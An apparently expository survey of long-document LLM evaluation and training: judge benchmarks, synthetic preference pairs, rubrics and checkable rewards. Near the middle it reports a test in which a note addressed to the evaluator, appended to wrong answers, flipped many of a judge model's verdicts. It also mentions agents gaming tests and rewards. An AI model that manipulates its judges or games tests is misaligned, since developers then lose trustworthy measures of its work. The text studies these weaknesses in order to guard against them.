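Performance on short text also poorly predicted performance on long text. On JudgeBench, a test of short answers with objectively correct labels, Opus 5.5 scored 94.7% and GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 84.4%. On the long inputs, Opus was about ten points behind GPT-5.6.

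### When the answers are the long part

Most of the text a judge reads in Long-RewardBench is in the input. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead tests judges on long answers, which average 9,250 tokens. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, combines six datasets with labels from human annotators and covers research reports, surveys of scientific fields, creative writing, medical reviews, and long chains of reasoning that end in a checkable answer.

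Seven models served as judges, one of them both with and without reasoning. Each judged the answers in up to four ways: without help, with a list of criteria, with a reference such as an expert's report or the correct answer, or with both criteria and a reference. The table shows the average percentage correct across the eight versions. On every task except the reasoning task, a judgment was correct if it ranked two answers in the same order as people had.

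| Task | Median length (tokens) | No help | Criteria | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, plain text | 9,600 | 55 | 71 | 63 |
| Research reports, full documents | 9,600 | 42 | 48 | 42 |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 35,900 | 55 | 62 | 61 |
| Scientific surveys, content | 35,900 | 58 | 49 | 54 |
| Creative writing | 2,200 | 58 | 58 | not tested |
| Medical reviews, insight | 4,500 | 52 | 48 | 50 |
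| Reasoning, final answer | 1,700 | 55 | 55 | 82 |

Qwen3-Max with a reference had the best result, an average of 67.4%. The average across all combinations of judge and method was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing between two answers. A score below 50% doesn't always mean that a judge did worse than guessing, because Chen and colleagues counted it as an error when a judge gave two reports the same score and the experts didn't.

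Excluding the reasoning and creative writing tasks, criteria add 3.3 points on average and references add 1.9. References seem to help more overall because in the reasoning task the judge only has to compare the final answer with the correct one. Giving a judge both was slightly worse overall than giving it the reference alone.

Criteria helped judges most with plain-text research reports, which people had scored for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well they followed instructions. Judges reached 71% on these reports, close to the 68% agreement reported among the experts themselves, although the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing. Criteria made judges less accurate when assessing the content of scientific surveys and the insight of medical reviews.

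The pay suggests that some of the people behind these labels read less closely than others. Chen and colleagues spent about $2,260 on 640 full-document research reports, each scored by at least two people, which comes to under $1.80 per score. At the book raters' pace, reading one report takes about 42 minutes, so someone who read every word would have earned roughly $2.50 an hour. Most of the reports are in Chinese, which makes reading time harder to estimate from token counts, but the annotators may well have skimmed.

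The medical reviews had a more generous budget. Eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology were paid about 100 yuan ($14) an hour to compare 90 pairs of reports. If the whole budget of 58,000 yuan went on these comparisons, each student spent about 48 minutes on each pair, enough to read both reports. Yet model judges did no better than guessing on these pairs. With only 90 pairs, each judge's score has a standard error of about five points, but the average across judges was close to 50% with every kind of help they were given.

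Four of the stronger judges tended to do worse on longer texts in three of the datasets, but some did better on longer pieces of creative writing, so length alone doesn't explain the errors. Chen and colleagues give an example of what can mislead a judge. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. A response of about 12,000 tokens covered the software at length and spent only a few sentences on the orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A long contract summary that barely mentions clause 41 could mislead a judge in the same way.

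Some judges also changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, in 21% to 56% of the medical comparisons depending on the judge. A developer can run each comparison in both orders and discard the pairs on which the verdict changes, but the remaining verdicts can still be wrong.

Chen and colleagues did not test GPT-5.6 or any Claude model. Given the gains on long inputs, current leading judges might also do better on long outputs, but the retest doesn't measure that.

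### Rare errors in book summaries

Kim and colleagues spent about $5,200 on readers' labels for claims about 26 novels, and also tested several model judges on the same kind of claims. None of the judges agreed closely with the readers, and agreement was weaker on unfaithful claims.

Overall agreement can hide a judge's failure to catch errors because most claims are faithful. Readers accepted about 91% of the claims by Claude 3 Opus, so a judge that approved every claim would agree with them about 91% of the time and catch no errors. A second judge that caught half of the unfaithful claims and wrongly rejected 5% of the faithful ones would have about the same agreement. Out of 100 claims, it would catch 4.5 of the 9 errors and reject about 4.5 faithful claims. The second judge would be far more useful for checking summaries, even though about half of its warnings would be wrong.

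Kim and colleagues' judge models date from 2024, and newer models would probably catch more errors. But Subramanian's sample has only 17 pairs at 64,000 tokens, which is too few to show that newer models can reliably judge claims about a whole novel.

### Judges of code and of agents' work

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges with people using coding tools, who had picked between two code completions, two edits or two chat answers. The researchers showed the judges each pair in both orders.

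| Setting | Best judge, consistent verdicts only | Best judge, all pairs | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 68.1% | 60.8% | 83.3% |
| Code edits | 56.1% | 47.0% | 66.7% |
| Chat about code | 67.4% | 57.6% | 70.0% |

The first column leaves out pairs on which a judge changed its verdict after the swap, and the second counts them as errors. The last column shows how often a majority of annotators agreed with the original user, based on only 30 examples per setting. For edits, the majority agreed with the user on 20 of the 30, with a margin of error of about 17 points, so the gap between people and judges is uncertain.

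To find out why judges and users disagreed, Mittal and colleagues listed criteria such as clarity and error handling. A language model marked which answer in each pair was better on each criterion. The researchers then fitted one formula to the users' choices and another to each judge's:

P(second answer chosen) = σ(β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + ... + βₙsₙ)

Here, s is 1 if the second answer is better on a criterion, −1 if the first is better and 0 if they are equal. Each weight β shows how strongly a criterion predicts the choice. If a criterion has a larger weight for a judge than for users, the judge overvalues it.

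Judges and users gave clearly different weights to eight criteria. In chat, judges preferred longer explanations and users preferred shorter ones. In code completion, judges gave more weight than users did to whether the code seemed to do the right thing, and less to clarity. But a user's choice isn't proof of quality. Someone who picks a completion in a few seconds may prefer tidy code with a bug, and a judge that spots the bug would then count as wrong.

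The typical example in this study has only 78 to 136 lines of code, so the study can't show how well judges would review changes to a whole codebase. Subramanian's tests on web agents come closer to that task. Experts labelled 292 attempts at tasks on websites for success and unintended side effects, and the judges read records of those attempts. When Opus 5.5 marked an attempt as successful, it was right 89% of the time, but it marked only 54% of the successful attempts as successful.

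Side effects were much harder to judge. The four generative judges, which write out a verdict, had F1 scores of 27% to 34%. Only 19 attempts had side effects, so the exact figures mean little. The judges saw shortened records, without screenshots and with at most 400 characters of the agent's reasoning per step, so some evidence may have been missing. A developer who uses a judge on shortened logs would have the same problem.

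### Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

Agreement with people matters for preference data only if it leads to better models, and *LongRM* includes a small test of this. The researchers had a model write two answers to each of 4,000 prompts about long documents. A judge scored both, and the model then trained on the higher-scoring answer. The table shows average scores on LongBench.

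| Model | Before training | Original judge chose | Trained judge chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.97 | 34.56 | 35.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.81 | 37.54 | 38.01 |

Both models got slightly worse when trained on answers chosen by the original judges, and slightly better when trained on answers chosen by the trained judges. The judges had improved by 16.2 points for Llama and 12.6 for Qwen on Long-RewardBench, but the models they helped train gained only 0.9 and 0.2 points. On summaries, the Llama model did no better with the trained judge than with the original. The reported results don't include a version with randomly chosen answers, so part of the gain may come from training on the model's own writing.

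Simple arithmetic explains why the gains may be small. Suppose that two answers differ in quality by d, and that a judge picks the better one with probability a. The average quality of its choices is then

average of the two answers + (2a − 1) × d/2

If two answers differ by four points, raising a judge's accuracy from 60% to 80% raises its average benefit over choosing at random from 0.4 to 1.2 points. If they differ by one point, the benefit rises only from 0.1 to 0.3. Two answers from the same model are often similar, so even a perfect judge may add little by choosing between them. Generating more answers widens the gap between the best and the worst, but then the judge has to find the best of many.

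A judge that is more accurate on pairs isn't necessarily better at picking a correct answer from a larger set. In Subramanian's tests, GPT-5.6 without reasoning beat Haiku 5.5 by 14 points on JudgeBench's short pairs. But when each model had to pick a correct answer out of 16, GPT-5.6 succeeded on 74.4% of questions and Haiku on 75.7%. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

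The scoring scale can matter as much as the choice of judge. When Opus 5.5 scored the 16 answers from 1 to 6, about ten tied for first place on average, and the top-ranked answer was correct 67.3% of the time (with ties split evenly). On a scale of 1 to 100, only about two tied, and the top-ranked answer was correct 90.7% of the time. These were short problems with checkable solutions, but the scale could have the same effect whenever a developer trains on the highest-scoring of several long answers.

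A model in training can also exploit weaknesses in its judge that ordinary preference pairs never test. Subramanian added a note addressed to the evaluator to the end of wrong answers. The note reversed 49% of the correct verdicts of Mercury-Decide, a decision model, but only 2.3% of Haiku's. A language model could discover such a trick during training, so Haiku might be the safer judge to train with, even though Mercury-Decide had been almost ten points more accurate on JudgeBench.

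## Can preference pairs be built so that the better answer is known in advance?

A developer can also generate two answers under conditions that should make one better, so no rater or judge has to compare them. Suppose a model is given only the page of the supply contract that contains clause 41 and is asked, "How much notice must the supplier give to end the contract?" It will almost certainly answer "thirty days". Given all 60 pages and the same question, it may overlook the clause and answer that the supplier can't leave early. The developer labels the single-page answer as the better one, then trains the model on this pair with the whole contract as the prompt.

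In short-to-long construction, a model answers a question about a long document, such as a contract, once from the single relevant page and once from the whole document. The answer from the single page is labeled as the better one. Nobody has to read the contract, but the label is reliable only if that page contains everything relevant to the question.

### Preferring the answer from the passage

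Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongPO*, applied this idea to books, scientific papers and code of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. They took up to four passages of at most 32,000 tokens from each document. A model wrote a question about each passage and answered it twice, once from the passage and once from the whole document. The answer from the passage became the preferred one. They chose the passage before the question because no program can reliably extract everything relevant to a given question, but a question written from a passage should be answerable from it.

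They also changed DPO, which normally compares the model in training with a frozen copy that reads the same prompt. The frozen copy handles long documents badly, so staying close to it would preserve its weaknesses. LongPO therefore gives the copy only the passage, and the score of an answer y becomes

β log [π_θ(y | whole document) / π_ref(y | passage)]

plus a constant that cancels out. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, which could originally read 32,000 tokens. ∞Bench has questions and summaries on texts of over 100,000 tokens, and RULER has artificial tasks such as finding a planted sentence.

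| Training, all on the same data | ∞Bench | RULER | LongBench-Chat (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 66.4 | 4.10 |
| Imitating the preferred answers | 30.0 | 73.2 | 4.25 |
| Ordinary DPO | 25.6 | 65.6 | 4.08 |
| LongPO | 39.3 | 86.1 | 5.42 |

Ordinary DPO did worse than imitating the preferred answers, so the preference labels helped here only with the changed reference. Two further rounds of training, on documents of up to 512,000 tokens, raised the ∞Bench score to 41.2.

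LongPO doesn't check its labels, and some probably mark the worse answer as better. As in Meta's method, a model given clause 7 but not clause 41 would answer that the supplier must deliver until 2030. Given the whole contract, it might correctly answer "Until 2030, unless the supplier gives thirty days' notice". LongPO would label the first answer as better and train the model to avoid the second.

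The instructions for writing questions add to this risk because they ask for questions that connect ideas "across the entire document", although the model sees only the passage. If the model asks about the main risks to the buyer, an answer based on one passage will probably be incomplete, but the label will still mark it as the better answer.

### Checking the answers against a key

In *SoLoPO*, Sun, Liao and colleagues (2025) criticise LongPO for not ensuring that the preferred answer is better. They use questions with known answers from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each question requires facts from several paragraphs. They put those paragraphs in a short text of about 1,100 tokens, then add random unrelated paragraphs to extend it to about 7,500. The model answers each question 32 times from the short text, and a program uses the known answer to select a good and a bad response.

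The training relies on a simple identity. If r is the score of an answer given a text, then

r(long, good) − r(long, bad) = [r(short, good) − r(short, bad)] + [r(long, good) − r(short, good)] + [r(short, bad) − r(long, bad)]

Suppose the good and bad answers score 2.0 and 0.5 with the short text, but 1.2 and 0.7 with the long one. The gap shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5 because the good answer loses 0.8 and the bad one gains 0.2. SoLoPO uses ordinary preference training to widen the gap on the short text, and separately trains the model to give the good answer the same score with either text. It leaves out the bad answer's change in score, partly because processing the long text twice is slow. At 9,000 tokens, this cut DPO's training time by 52%.

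The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns cover only question answering. LongBench v2 is the multiple-choice benchmark by Bai and colleagues.

| Training | LongBench | RULER | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 44.0 | 29.3 |
| DPO, short texts | 43.2 | 56.6 | 25.5 |
| DPO, long texts | 46.9 | 62.2 | 29.7 |
| LongPO's method, SoLoPO's pairs | 43.7 | 52.2 | 29.6 |
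| SoLoPO with DPO | 47.8 | 62.8 | 35.2 |

SoLoPO beat DPO trained on long texts by less than a point on the first two tests, and by 5.5 points on LongBench v2, whose documents are much longer than the training texts. With ORPO, another preference method, Sun and colleagues report that SoLoPO gained 10.9 points on LongBench over training on short texts, and 4.2 points over training on long texts.

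The SoLoPO paper suggests that SoLoPO beats the released LongPO model because SoLoPO's labels are checked. The released model was trained on real documents with unchecked labels and scored 33.3 on LongBench v2. LongPO's method scored only 29.6 when trained on SoLoPO's checked pairs, so checking can't be the whole explanation. Longer and more realistic documents may matter as much.

The theory behind SoLoPO assumes that extra text never makes it easier to tell the good answer from the bad one. That is reasonable when the extra text is unrelated paragraphs, but not when it contains clause 41. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that when the whole document is relevant, as in translation, the short and long texts are the same and the method becomes ordinary preference training. Summarising a contract raises a similar problem, because a developer can't cut the contract down to the relevant parts without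 first deciding what matters.

### Producing bad answers on purpose

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *LOGO*, had no reliable way to detect a model's mistakes on long documents, so they induced mistakes deliberately. They cut each document into pieces of 512 tokens and counted the entities, such as names and dates, that each piece shared with the question. A model wrote the preferred answer from pieces with many matches. It wrote one rejected answer from pieces with few matches and another from a mixture of the two. For example, a model asked about terminating a contract but given only the clauses on invoices and packaging might invent a notice period.

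Training prompts contained 16 pieces, or about 8,000 tokens. To simulate longer documents, Tang and colleagues skipped some of the position numbers that a model uses to track word order. This left gaps between the pieces, so that the text seemed to span as many as 80,000 tokens. However, the gaps contained no text that could distract the model. Training took 16 hours on one machine with eight processors.

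For a Llama-3-8B model that accepts 80,000 tokens, the LongBench average rose from 42.3 to 47.0 and the summarisation score rose from 22.2 to 28.1. The better of two versions of conventional training on long examples gave an average of 42.8.

Counting shared entities is a crude test of relevance. The question "May the supplier end the contract early?" contains no names, dates or amounts, so it would share no entities with clause 41, even though the clause answers it. The clause could then be treated as irrelevant, and a correct answer based on it would be labelled the rejected one.

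### Searching for pieces that work together

Scoring pieces separately also misses those that are useful only in combination, such as clause 41 and the definition that turns its thirty days into working days. *Chunks as Arms* (Duan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with LongMab, which tries different sets of pieces and learns which ones lead to correct answers. The paper also uses MuSiQue questions and adds random Wikipedia articles to bring the text to between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

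LongMab treats the pieces like slot machines with unknown payouts. In round t, it selects the pieces with the highest values of

μ + α √(2 ln t / n)

Here μ is the piece's estimated reward, based on how good the answers were when it was included, n is how often LongMab has selected it, and α controls how strongly the method favors pieces it has rarely selected. Suppose α is 0.3 in round 10. A piece selected nine times with μ at 0.6 scores 0.81, while a piece selected once with μ at 0.3 scores 0.94, so LongMab selects the second piece again. To start the search, the model is shown the correct answer and describes the evidence for it, and the pieces most similar to that description get the highest initial values.

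Each answer's score is the average of two measures: whether it contains the known answer word for word, and how much its wording overlaps with the known answer (F1). If the known answer is "thirty working days", the answer "thirty days" scores 0 on the first measure and 0.8 on the second, for an average of 0.4, while "thirty working days" scores 1. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the preference pair.

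Training on LongMab's pairs raised the average F1 score across five sets of questions from 41.0 to 47.4 for a Llama model and from 33.3 to 42.3 for a Qwen model. Training on LOGO's kind of pairs gave 42.7 and 37.9, and imitating only LongMab's preferred answers gave 40.5 and 38.4. Learning from bad answers as well as good ones helped here, unlike in the LongPO experiment with ordinary DPO. The answer key may explain the difference, but the documents were also much shorter.

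The Llama model gained 15.6 points on MuSiQue, the source of its training questions, but only 2.0 and 4.4 on two sets of questions about long stories. Duan and colleagues also trained the Llama model on LongReward's data, and it scored 39.9. That is weak evidence against LongReward, because the scoring favors short answers that match a key, which LongMab trains for.

### Letting a model choose the questions

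Other projects generate the questions and answers but not the preference labels. LongMagpie (2025) gives a model a document and has it continue with a user's question. This assumes that a model trained to answer users has also learned what they ask. WildLong (2025) extracts features such as the type of task and document from real users' requests and recombines them into new instructions. It assumes that the generating model can fit the new instructions to a new document and answer them correctly.

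To turn such data into preference pairs, a developer would need to add a worse answer and have some reason to believe the original is better. The choice of questions also limits what a model can learn from the pairs. A model used to generate questions about the supply contract is more likely to produce one about payment terms than one about whether the buyer could survive a sudden end to deliveries, which depends on the buyer's stocks and other suppliers.

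### How much of the document the answers use

*LongForge* examined the text that training answers use in LongMagpie and six other datasets. Its analyser has a model read every piece of a document, mark the sentences that support the answer, and link them to the answer's sentences. A program then computes four measures:

- Breadth is the number of separate stretches of text that the answer uses.
- Depth is the longest chain of reasoning steps written in the answer, ignoring steps that only reword something.
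- Correctness is the share of steps that follow from the evidence or earlier statements.
- Completeness is the share of the requested items that the answer provides.

Suppose an answer reports the thirty days' notice and then the definition of working days. It concludes that deliveries could stop six weeks after notice, and adds that the buyer could be without supplies for over four months, because a replacement takes six months. The answer uses three stretches of text, so its breadth is 3. Its depth is 2, because the first two statements only repeat the contract and the last two draw conclusions.

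The table orders the datasets by average input length. LongMIT combines several documents in one prompt, and LongFaith builds written reasoning from known answers and citations. SeaLong chooses the answers that agree best with a model's other attempts. LongAlpaca and LongAlign both contain model-written questions about papers and books.

| Dataset | Input (tokens) | Average breadth | Answers with no intermediate reasoning |
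|---|---|---|---|
| LongFaith | 2,600 | 3.5 | 27% |
| LongMagpie | 5,500 | 6.5 | 49% |
| LongAlpaca | 12,600 | 11.2 | 35% |
| LongAlign | 16,100 | 6.3 | 48% |
| SeaLong | 19,200 | 4.1 | 40% |
| LongReward | 21,900 | 12.4 | 54% |
| LongMIT | 69,600 | 6.4 | 51% |

LongMIT's inputs are 26 times as long as LongFaith's, but its answers use less than twice as many pieces of text. Across all the samples, the number of pieces that provide evidence grows roughly as document length to the power of 0.15, so a document ten times as long has only about 40% more of them. Answers use 12.1% of a document's pieces on average, but only 2.5% in LongMIT, which is equivalent to a page and a half of the supply contract.

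A good answer can use little of a document. An answer about the notice period needs only a few sentences, though the model may have to search the whole document to find them. But if nearly every training example relies on only a few sentences, the model gets much more practice at finding a passage than at weighing a whole document.

None of the seven datasets comes from LongPO, SoLoPO, LOGO or LongMab, but the designs of these four impose similar limits. In SoLoPO and LongMab, the relevant paragraphs stay the same however much unrelated text surrounds them, so the evidence can't grow with the length of the document. In LongPO, each question needs only one passage, though that passage can be long.

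Chen and colleagues' results fit this pattern. At 128,000 tokens, LongPO raised a Qwen model's score for finding planted text from 26.9 to 88.2, and its score for counting words across the text from 28.2 to 49.8. When they trained Mistral further on longer documents, its average for finding text rose slightly, from 96.9 to 97.3, while its average for counting fell from 71.6 to 69.2. They reasonably left the counting tasks out of their main comparison because models struggle with counting itself. Counting words is also very different from judging what matters in a contract.

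LongPO raised Mistral's summarisation score on ∞Bench from 22.1 to 27.1, and LOGO also improved summaries. But Zhang and colleagues saw much of the same improvement with a reward model that was not given the document, so better writing could account for some of the gains.

### A human audit and a better recipe

To test the analyser, two PhD students who work on long-document models each checked 346 samples. They calculated the four measures from the stored links between evidence and answer, then compared their results with the program's. The stricter student found major errors in 0.3% of the values for breadth, 2.6% for depth, 10.4% for correctness and 2.0% for completeness. The students started from links that a model had drawn, so they could probably catch a wrong link more easily than evidence the model had missed in a very long document.

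The audit also doesn't show that the answers cover what matters in the document. *LongForge* takes the list of required items from the question alone. "Summarise this contract" might be treated as one item, and summary A would then count as complete without clause 41.

High scores on these measures don't guarantee better training data, either. In 29% of LongMagpie's samples, more than half of the reasoning steps were unsupported, and 13.5% of its answers provided nothing that the question asked for. Yet models trained on LongMagpie had better average results than those trained on any of the other six datasets. Two of the researchers behind *LongForge* had also worked on LongMagpie, so they had little reason to exaggerate its flaws.

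The remedy is to generate five questions about each document, each needing evidence from several places and relying on different parts of the document from the others. When the analyser finds an unsupported step or a missing item, the model receives a list of the faults and tries again, up to three times. A version called LongForge-N joins the questions about each document into one conversation, which raises the share of the document used to 52%.

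A Qwen3.5-4B model averaged 57.9 on six benchmarks after training on LongForge-N and 54.7 after training on LongMagpie. A version with one question per document scored 56.9. When the researchers selected questions from the same pool to match the older datasets' breadth and depth, that score fell by 1.2 points. Using more of the document seems to help, though the experiment didn't separate breadth from depth. On LongBench summaries, however, a Llama model scored 24.3 with LongForge-N and 24.8 with LongAlign. LongBench scores summaries by their overlap with a reference, so their coverage could easily improve without raising the score.

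These are examples to imitate, like the synthetic data that failed to improve ProLong, and not preference pairs. But for 2,406 questions, the model's first answer failed the check and a later one passed, so a developer could pair the two and label the failed answer as rejected. Each label would depend on the analyser, and the process takes many requests to a model, about 137 for each accepted question.

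### Errors and padding

In LongPO, any error in the answer generated from the passage becomes part of the preferred answer. After the first round, the newly trained model also writes the questions and answers for longer documents, so systematic errors can carry over from one round to the next. An answer key prevents many of these errors, but it works best for questions with short, fixed answers, and there is no such key for a summary of a contract.

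Padding can also make the task too easy. If random Wikipedia articles surround a paragraph about a supplier's notice period, a model can find that paragraph by its subject alone. In a real contract, every page is about the supplier, the buyer and their obligations. None of these studies tested how much their models relied on such cues. Padding might be one reason LongMab's gains were smaller on long stories, although the questions about those stories also differed in kind from its training questions.

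A developer could make the search harder by padding with clauses from other supply contracts. But one of those clauses might set a different notice period, and the answer labeled wrong could then be correct for the padded text. The more the padding resembles the relevant text, the less certain the label becomes. LongPO and, for judges, *LongRM* use the rest of the same document as padding, which is realistic but carries the same risk.

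### Who decides what matters

Pairs built in these ways can favour an answer that is correct or better supported, but they do not show which true facts people consider most important. For example, a summary that reports the invoice address and one that reports clause 41 may both be accurate, in which case an answer key gives no basis for ranking them.

A developer could build a pair by removing clause 41, which sets the notice period, having a model summarise both versions of the contract, and preferring the summary of the complete version. If both summaries leave out the notice period, the label is no better than a guess. A program that removed clauses at random would be as likely to delete the invoice address as clause 41, and so would teach the model that both belong in a summary. Someone who understands the buyer's position would have to choose which clauses to remove.

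## Can checklists and checkable answers take the place of preferences?

A lawyer can read a supply contract once and write a rubric listing the clauses that matter to the buyer and that a good summary must include. A language model can then check any number of summaries against the rubric. For a question with a single right answer, the developer needs only that answer to check responses. In both cases, people specify what makes an answer good instead of judging particular answers.

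Each criterion in a rubric usually has a weight, and errors can have negative weights. A short rubric for the contract might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that the supplier can leave on thirty days' notice | 5 | No | Yes |
| Mentions that a replacement supplier needs six months | 4 | No | Yes |
| Gives the delivery schedule | 3 | Yes | Yes |
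| Gives the payment terms | 2 | Yes | No |
| Includes an obligation that isn't in the contract | −4 | No | No |

A summary's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by 14, the sum of the positive weights. Summary A scores 5/14, or 0.36, and summary B scores 12/14, or 0.86. The weights prevent polish from making up for the missing clause, as it could when LongReward averaged four qualities equally.

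### One reading, many scores

Reading a 128,000-token document takes about nine hours. If a person reads it once to write a rubric, and a model then uses that rubric to score 10,000 answers, the reading works out to 3.2 seconds of human time per answer. Comparisons take more human time than that, because each one adds 1.5 minutes however many the rater makes. Making 10,000 of them would take 250 hours on top of the reading.

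A preference label is also tied to two particular answers. As training changes the model's answers, the developer needs new labels or a reward model that still works on the new answers, whereas a rubric also applies to answers written later.

In practice, few rubrics are used to score 10,000 answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a model write 16 answers to each prompt and go through the prompts about 1.3 times, so each rubric was used to score roughly 21 answers. At that rate, a nine-hour reading works out to about 26 minutes per answer. To bring that down to a few seconds, a developer has to reuse the rubric for many training runs and models. The developer also needs rubrics for many documents, because a model learns little about other contracts from 10,000 scores on one contract.

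Rubrics save people time only if a model does the scoring. In JudgmentBench, attorneys took more than twice as long to score an answer against a rubric as to compare two answers.

### Questions with one right answer

An answer key removes the need for human reading altogether if a program can produce the questions and answers. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, did this in four steps:

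1. A program starts at a Wikipedia page and follows eight links. A language model chooses each next page from up to five candidates.
2. A model writes a question that requires every page on this path, with the answer on the last page. It paraphrases names, dates and places so that a keyword search won't find the answer.
3. A search agent tries each question five times, and the researchers discard any question it never answers correctly.
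4. The program builds a text of about 128,000 tokens from the pages on the path and pages from one successful search. It first adds pages that the agent opened but didn't cite, then pages that appeared in the search results but that the agent never opened. It shuffles them all.

This produced 2,815 questions. The padding consists of pages that a capable agent had considered while looking for the same answer, so it is harder to ignore than random articles would be.

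A model judge checks each final answer against the key. But a correct answer can result from faulty reasoning. In one example, a model correctly answers "Moroccan-Swedish" after relying on the song "Love Game", although the path runs through "Just Dance". Lin and colleagues therefore add a score for naming the people, places and things on the path:

reward = 0.7 + 0.3e if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

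Here e is the share of these entities that a response names, divided by the highest share among the responses to the same question. If one response names all eight, a correct response that names six scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925, and one that names two scores 0.775.

A wrong response gets no reward even if it names all eight entities, because otherwise the model could get 0.3 by listing every name in the text. When the researchers gave the entity score to all responses, the model earned a higher total reward in training but answered fewer questions correctly.

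The table shows averages over five tests of long-document reasoning. The third column gives the best result from three existing training datasets.

| Model | Before training | Best existing dataset | LongTraceRL, correctness only | LongTraceRL, full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.3 | 56.5 | 53.7 | 59.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 42.7 | 40.9 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.5 | 63.3 | 62.3 | 63.7 |

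The gains are uneven, and a lead of 0.4 points for the largest model could easily be due to chance. Lin and colleagues also report the best of ten saved versions of each model, which tends to raise the scores.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, nearly all of the gain depended on the entity score. A weight of 0.3 worked better than 0.1 (58.3) or 0.5 (57.1), and giving the score to wrong answers as well lowered the average to 57.1. Padding with random pages lowered the average to 55.7, and padding with pages from a single search lowered it to 56.7. Only about 1% of the random pages mentioned an entity from the path, compared with half of the pages in the full method. This supports the suspicion that random padding makes training too easy.

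The method suits questions with one short answer, such as "How many working days' notice must the supplier give?" It does not directly train a model to select what a summary should include.

### Tests for code

For code, tests serve as the answer key. A test runs part of a program and compares the result with the expected one. After an agent edits a codebase, the developer can run new tests that pass only if the requested change works, and existing tests that fail if the edit broke something else. The agent gets a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The code's maintainers have often written many of the tests already, and no rater has to read the repository.

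Tests check only the behaviour that someone thought to test. If an agent renames a function and breaks the payment module, the tests catch this only if one of them runs the affected code. Ordinary tests also can't distinguish readable code from tangled code that returns the same results, or one well-designed function from five near-copies. An agent that rewrites three unrelated files along with the requested fix still earns the full reward if the tests pass. It may even write code that returns the right values only for the tested inputs, so developers usually keep some tests hidden.

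Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point to evaluations that combine tests with rubrics to assess coding agents. A criterion such as "Changes no file unrelated to the request" could catch some problems that tests miss, but a person or model has to read the changes and enough of the surrounding code to apply it.

### Rubrics that a model writes from documents

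If a model writes the rubrics, experts don't have to read the documents either. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, started with about 100,000 documents from a US government archive of scientific and technical reports. A model analysed each document, then wrote questions, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. Automatic checks rejected rubrics with missing parts, but no person reviewed each criterion.

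The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, which makes above-average answers to a prompt more likely. The model wrote 32 answers to each question without seeing the passage, and a judge that could see the passage scored them against the rubric. On new questions, the model's average score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. A version trained only to imitate example answers scored 41.8%.

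The same judge scored the answers in training and in the final test, so some of this gain may come from the model learning what that judge scores highly. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge this and do not report checking the judge's scores against human ratings. Tests with fixed answers provide independent evidence. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, accuracy rose from 25.2%, about the level of guessing, to 33.9%. On two sets of mathematics problems, it rose by only 0.9 and 2.8 points. All these results come from a single training run.

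Since the trained model never saw the documents, the experiment doesn't test how well it reads them. A developer could put the whole document in the model's prompt and keep the rest of the method, but it is unknown whether the results would be as good.

Bhattarai and colleagues also show how a rubric can reduce random scoring errors. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the error in the total score falls by a factor of

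M = (w₁ + w₂ + ... + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + ... + wₙ²)

With equal weights, M equals the number of criteria. For the contract's four positive criteria, M is 196/54, or about 3.6. If the lawyer raised the weight for clause 41 from 5 to 20, M would fall to about 2.0, because the score would then depend mostly on one verdict. The lawyer therefore has to balance giving the clause its due weight against relying too much on a single check.

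### Rubrics that experts write

In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people write every criterion for 101 research tasks, such as comparing products or analysing a historical event. One expert drafted the prompt and its rubric, a second reviewed them, and a third made final changes. Most of the experts were skilled in designing tasks but not specialists in each subject.

The project took over 2,800 hours, including the work on the prompts, and produced 2,593 criteria. That is about 28 hours per task, or 65 minutes per criterion. An expert could probably set the weights for three of the criteria in the contract example in minutes, but deciding which criteria belong on the list takes much longer.

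To check model judges, nine experts graded 303 reports against the rubrics. The judges' agreement with the experts on whether a report met each criterion was 0.72 to 0.76 on macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Allowing "partly met" as a third verdict lowered agreement to between 0.53 and 0.57. Including short examples in a criterion raised agreement by about one to four points.

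When a language model rewrote the criteria to add detail, agreement fell by about 20 points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that automatic expansion can't replace expert work. But if the experts graded against the original wording, part of the drop may have come from the judge correctly applying stricter new wording.

Expert rubrics take too long to write for most training sets. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write reports, using about 9,000 prompts. If experts had spent 28 hours on the rubric for each prompt, the full set would have taken about 250,000 hours, or 125 years of full-time work for one person. The researchers instead had a model write most of the rubrics, after a web search on each question.

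During training, the model that wrote the rubrics also compared several new answers to the same question and added criteria for strengths or faults that the rubric didn't cover. A program kept the added criteria that best distinguished the answers and removed any on which every answer scored the same.

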